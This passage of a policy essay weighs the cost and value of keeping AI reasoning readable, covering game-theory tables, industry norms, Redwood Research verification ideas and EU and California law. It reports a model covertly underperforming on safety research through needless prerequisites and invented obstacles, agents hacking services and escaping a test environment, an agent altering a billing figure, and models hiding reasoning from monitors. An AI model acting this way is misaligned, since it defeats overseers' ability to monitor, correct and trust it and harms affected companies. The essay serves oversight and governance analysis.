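Readable reasoning can also help courts and regulators. In *Suspicious Minds*, Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter (2026) argue that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that developers must not make their models more capable in ways that make them harder for people to scrutinise. They point to several incidents in 2026 besides the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May, Anthropic's agents sent a false tip to a real police department, and Google's Gemini broke out of a third-party test environment and hacked several companies.

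In the billing case, a written record could help settle who is at fault. If the faulty program undercharges a million customers by 45 cents each, the billing company loses $450,000. The company might blame the developer for training an agent that cheats, while the developer blames the company for leaving an ambiguous note about the test. The company has the better argument if the agent wrote that changing the figure was quicker than fixing the code, but the developer does if the agent wrote that it took the note as an instruction to treat the old total as out of date.

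The CoT would be evidence, but a court couldn't take it at face value, because models sometimes write reasons that didn't determine what they did. A legislature could also make developers liable for the damage their agents cause, whatever the reasoning was. The injured company would then have less need for the CoT to get its money back, but engineers would still need it to prevent a repeat.

Accountability can also give a developer a reason not to keep a record of its model's reasoning. *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, an opinion piece by Galetti (2026), suggests that a company that doesn't know what its model was thinking has nothing to disclose to investors. Galetti speculates that this made a less transparent architecture attractive to OpenAI. He offers no direct evidence for that motive, and OpenAI itself published the tests that showed Astra's decline.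 The incentive could still exist, because a readable CoT can help the other side in court. Lawmakers could reverse it by presuming the developer is at fault when it has kept no usable record.

### When the CoT is incomplete

Critics of accepting the tax first argue that the CoT leaves out some of a model's reasoning. Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor at Arizona State University, says that developers never trained models to write a faithful account of their reasoning. The Chinese-language commentary *當思考鏈拒絕被閱讀 AI推理追蹤的審計危機與可控性焦慮* (張, 2026) cites him and a July 2026 paper in which filler text raised leading models' accuracy by up to 13 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 also satisfied a hidden arithmetic rule using filler text, and none of the work was visible to a CoT monitor.

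*GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, describes a more practical failure that OpenAI found. Researchers noticed that when Astra worked on safety research, it added needless prerequisites, gave up on solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. In most of these sessions, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

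The researchers then gave Astra matched coding tasks. It completed about 16% of the items on a hidden checklist when they described the work as capabilities research, but about 10% when they described it as safety research. Telling Astra to be careful widened the gap by half. Marcus Williams, quoted by thezvi, said there was no evidence of a strategy and that Astra might have found the tasks dubious without wanting to refuse.

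A company that relied on the CoT alone would have missed this. OpenAI found it from the agent's actions and confirmed it by comparing results. Developers need such comparisons no matter how readable their models' CoT is. The CoT did contain faint signs, often a brief ethical doubt, that the researchers could follow up.

These failures narrow the argument for accepting the drawbacks of monitorable models but don't defeat it. A study from October 2026, which 張 also cites, found that a model's chain of thought stays monitorable only when the misconduct requires non-trivial computation. A developer that wants to catch elaborate sabotage therefore has a better reason to accept those drawbacks than one that mainly wants to catch careless work.

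### False confidence

An incomplete CoT can be worse than none if it leads a monitor to ignore other evidence. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue to a problem. In the British simulation that Exame describes, the monitor missed 19% of violations without the CoT and 51% with it.

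A developer can prevent this loss by running two monitors, one given only the actions and the other given the CoT as well. Either can raise an alert. In the simulation, the pair would have missed at most 19% of violations, because the second monitor could add alerts but couldn't cancel any. However, two monitors raise more false alarms than one. If each wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, the pair flags up to 2%, which could double the reviewers' work.

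Managers can also put too much trust in a readable CoT and relax other protections. 張 reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in October 2026 that CoT transparency was an important foundation for governance but not enough by itself. Nadella argued for systems that remain safe even when nobody can fully trust the model. But a company with good controls still gains something from a readable CoT, because it can reveal a plan that nobody wrote a rule against.

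### A benefit that may not last

Thezvi expects that OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring has lost its value where it matters most, or soon will. OpenAI's researchers are less pessimistic but also expect monitoring to get harder. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told critics of Astra that this would happen regardless of architecture. Korbak attributed the decline in Astra's monitorability to its greater intelligence.

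*OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* quotes an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Claude Fable 5.1. For example, if Fable completed 20% of the tasks, Astra would have completed about 68%.

The tax can still be worth accepting if readable reasoning is useful only for a short time, because most of the tax is an ongoing expense. If readable reasoning stops being useful in two years, the developer can stop paying for longer CoTs then. It can't recover the business it lost to faster rivals, but it will have had two years of better evidence, and researchers will have had two years to develop other methods.

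The objection is stronger against particular sacrifices. If models become harder to monitor mainly because they become more intelligent, a company that gives up an efficient architecture may preserve very little monitorability. Suppose an architecture without loops costs 15% more. The extra cost might be worthwhile if a monitor then catches 85% of sabotage attempts instead of 60%, but not if it catches 62%.

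The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed are stricter. In a joint letter quoted in the same article, they say that companies shouldn't pursue developments that further reduce monitorability while they rely on it for safety. Taken literally, this rule would stop much more than looping. OpenAI's lifecycle study found that models that predict text better also reason better without a CoT, so even ordinary progress in initial training could violate the rule. A workable version would have to set a limit on how much monitorability can be lost.

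### When a rival can gain by dropping it

A company that keeps its models monitorable may also lose customers to one that doesn't. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to keep their models monitorable. The table gives A's profit and then B's, in arbitrary units.

| | B keeps monitorability | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps monitorability | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| A drops it | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

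If company B keeps monitorability, company A gets 10 by dropping it and 8 by keeping it. If B drops it, A gets 5 by dropping it too and 3 by keeping it. A does better by dropping it in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore drop it and get 5 each, although they would get 8 each if both kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither company can escape it by acting alone.

Dropping monitorability gains each company two points whatever the other does. An agreement becomes unnecessary if keeping it becomes more than two points cheaper or more valuable. Suppose better software reduces the tax and saves three points for any company that keeps its model monitorable:

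| | B keeps monitorability | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps monitorability | 11, 11 | 6, 10 |
| A drops it | 10, 6 | 5, 5 |

A now gets more by keeping monitorability than by dropping it, whether B keeps it (11 versus 10) or drops it (6 versus 5). Both companies therefore keep it out of self-interest. Private benefits worth three points, such as faster debugging or customers who pay more for a monitorable model, would have the same effect. A one-point improvement wouldn't be enough, because a company whose competitor keeps monitorability would still get 10 by dropping it and only 9 by keeping it.

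Customers could also change the payoffs by avoiding a company that drops monitorability alone. If that company gets 7 instead of 10, and the other original payoffs stay the same, A should keep monitorability if it expects B to keep it (8 against 7) and drop it if it expects B to drop it (5 against 3). Each company then needs reassurance that the other will keep monitorability more than it needs the threat of penalties, and credible public reporting might provide that reassurance.

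With the original payoffs, an agreement needs a penalty of more than two points, or more than four if inspectors catch only half of violations. Repeated dealings can also discourage cheating. Suppose a company that secretly drops monitorability gets 10 points a round until its rival finds out, after which both drop it and get 5. If companies value each round at 80% of the one before, cheating benefits a company only if its rival takes five or more rounds to find out. An agreement about hidden architecture therefore depends on quick detection.

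The tables show payoffs only for the two developers. If a model that nobody can monitor breaks into another company's systems, neither payoff includes that company's loss. The public may therefore want the developers to keep their models monitorable even when both would gain by not doing so.

### How large a tax an agreement can bear

Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe the same coordination problem in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They consider voluntary agreements between companies, domestic policy and international agreements, and argue that the choice depends on how large the monitorability tax is compared with the benefit to society.

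If the monitorability tax is small, a public promise may hold, because a company gains little by breaking it. A larger tax makes breaking the promise profitable, and a government may have to impose the same rule on every developer in the country. If the tax is large enough that foreign developers could take over the market, a domestic rule could push the work abroad, and governments would need an international agreement. If the tax exceeds the benefit to society, there is no good reason to accept it.

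Nobody knows which case applies, because published estimates of the efficiency lost differ widely and measure different things:

| Source of the estimate | Claimed gain in efficiency | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *SMELT* | 1.07 to 1.22 times | Training computation for looped models, with memory and parameters closely matched |
| Kahn | 2 to 10 times | Computation for looped models, in studies he doesn't name |
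| 張 | 2.7 to 3.7 times | Cost of the thinking stage in HybridAgent, which reasons in hidden states |
| Informal survey of AI safety researchers | 10 times | Hidden-state reasoning at the time of human-level AI |

The *SMELT* figure is the most carefully controlled, but it covers models with two loops, the mildest departure from ordinary designs. HybridAgent's figure applies only to thinking. If thinking is half of an agent's cost, making it three times cheaper cuts the total by a third, a gain of 1.5 times. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* reports a language model's estimate that doubling the number of layers by looping is worth 0.03 of a model generation, compared with about 0.25 for doubling the real layers. That estimate is weak evidence, but equal-computation experiments also suggest that repeating layers is worth less than adding new ones.

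One of the IAPS report's authors conducted the survey, and was less hopeful soon after finishing it. The tenfold figure was the median, and answers varied enormously. The author guessed that hidden-state reasoning would probably prevail if it were more than about three times as efficient. Some CoTs from OpenAI's o3 were also hard to decipher, which suggested that reinforcement learning might make reasoning unreadable even without a new architecture. The author still leaned towards trying to preserve the CoT, but thought the case for this was less clear than at the start of the project.

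The IAPS report recommends that developers publish monitorability tests, that governments prepare ways to verify compliance, and that outside researchers look for ways to monitor the next generation of architectures in case the current ones disappear. These steps would be useful however large the tax turns out to be.

Dropping readable reasoning can also have benefits besides lower computing costs. Kahn notes that a model with a partly hidden CoT is harder for rivals to distil. Companies that already encrypt the CoT, as the main American developers do, benefit less from this.

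### What companies have agreed to

In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum published four norms for the industry: developers should publish monitorability tests, avoid training the CoT to look nice, prefer architectures that need a CoT for long reasoning, and treat monitorability as a key safety feature when they choose algorithms, data and designs. Under the last norm, a developer might reject a change that slightly improves capability but makes the CoT much less legible. The forum does not recommend that companies publish the CoT itself, because this could pressure them to clean it up for the public.

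The norms on training and architecture begin with "all else equal", a condition rarely met when a design saves money. The forum also says that other considerations may override several of its recommendations. The norm on architecture no longer applies once interpretability tools offer similar insight.

When the press reported that Astra used loops, former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler wrote that if this was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few "redlines". The forum's text is much weaker than a red line. Astra still needs a chain of thought for long reasoning, so OpenAI could plausibly claim to have followed the norm.

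Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies might copy the method and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard, which he said would need careful technical specifications and political will.

If the standard banned recurrence, it would prohibit a 100-layer model that runs its layers twice but allow an ordinary 1,000-layer model, which Astral Codex Ten describes as just as unwise as looping 100 layers ten times. A limit on opaque serial depth would apply to all of these designs.

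### How outsiders could check

Davies and Bearman give coordination as one reason to publish their indicators, which would let companies see whether their rivals are keeping their models monitorable. But the audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found gaps at all three. The indicators also describe how a model behaves in tests, and tests can take a long time to reveal a change of design.

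Redwood Research therefore wants companies to report on architecture directly, perhaps every six months. The reports would cover any product or internal prototype at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. A company can abandon a prototype more easily than a finished model, so early reports are more likely to change its decision.

Under this proposal, outside evaluators wouldn't need to see the design. A company could state its models' opaque serial depth as a multiple of a known open model's. Redwood Research has published a method for calculating this depth. Evaluators would then interview employees, who could also tell them in confidence if the company had made false statements.

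An accurate depth figure can still mislead. Greenblatt, quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, points out that a developer could set a model's depth "dial" low but easily be able to turn it up. He wants companies to disclose whether more loops, perhaps after a little fine-tuning, would make the model more capable. An inspector could check by running the model at several depth settings.

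Evaluators could also compare a model's progress with and without a CoT. Suppose models have typically gained four points on tests without a CoT for every ten they gained overall. If a new training method adds two points overall and five without a CoT, it has shifted an unusual amount of reasoning out of the text, whatever the company says about its design.

Redwood's final check is a stress test in which the model attempts a forbidden side task without alerting a monitor. Testers first simply tell the model to avoid detection, then improve the prompt, and then fine-tune the model to hide better. Some fine-tuning is necessary because a model might otherwise not try its hardest. Redwood also asks each company to publish how it trades performance against monitorability, and roughly what share of its research goes into architectures that could hide reasoning.

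Interviews work only if employees feel free to talk. Korbak says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Mikita Balesni says he and his colleagues had been pressing inside the company for industry-wide commitments on monitorability. OpenAI disputes their account, but employees elsewhere may now hesitate to speak to an evaluator. A verification scheme would therefore need written protection for them.

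### Promises and binding duties

The proposals and promises go further on monitorability than the law does:

| Measure | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum norms | Testing, training and architecture | Voluntary, with broad exceptions |
| Davies and Bearman's indicators | Published test results and outside access to the CoT | Proposal, which companies follow in part |
| Redwood Research's reports | Architecture, stress tests and trade-offs | Proposal |
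| OpenAI's limit on lost monitorability | Its own models | Promise, with no published limit |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk management for the most capable general-purpose models | Voluntary to sign, but a way to show compliance with the AI Act |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Transparency of high-risk systems | Binding once the high-risk rules apply |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Disclosure about catastrophic risks | Binding |

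Article 13 requires high-risk AI systems to be sufficiently transparent, but as 張 notes, it doesn't specify that this must be done through the CoT. A provider might comply with good documentation and clear instructions even if the model reasons entirely in hidden states. The Code of Practice comes closer, because it includes the CoT in what counts as adequate access for a company's own evaluators. But it doesn't oblige the developer to build a model that writes out much of its reasoning.

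OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the California act and the EU code. In some cases, the framework also covers models that OpenAI uses only internally, where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. An agent that hides a plan from its monitors would seem to pose that risk. The developer then has to assess and manage it, but can do so with stricter sandboxes or better action monitoring instead of keeping the model's reasoning readable.

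In a policy statement, OpenAI also promised to push for mandatory national safety requirements based on models' capabilities, work with other developers on voluntary standards, and advocate compatible rules abroad. It backed four California bills, including SB 813, on independent safety assessments, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors. These commitments could lead to binding duties, but supporting a bill doesn't oblige OpenAI to keep any model monitorable.

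OpenAI's most relevant promise is not to accept a loss of monitorability beyond a certain limit. Infobae points out that the company hasn't said where the limit is or how outsiders could check it. OpenAI could make the promise testable by publishing a minimum detection rate at a stated false positive rate, along with the tasks and monitor it uses. An evaluator could then check whether GPT-6.2 Astra is still within the limit.
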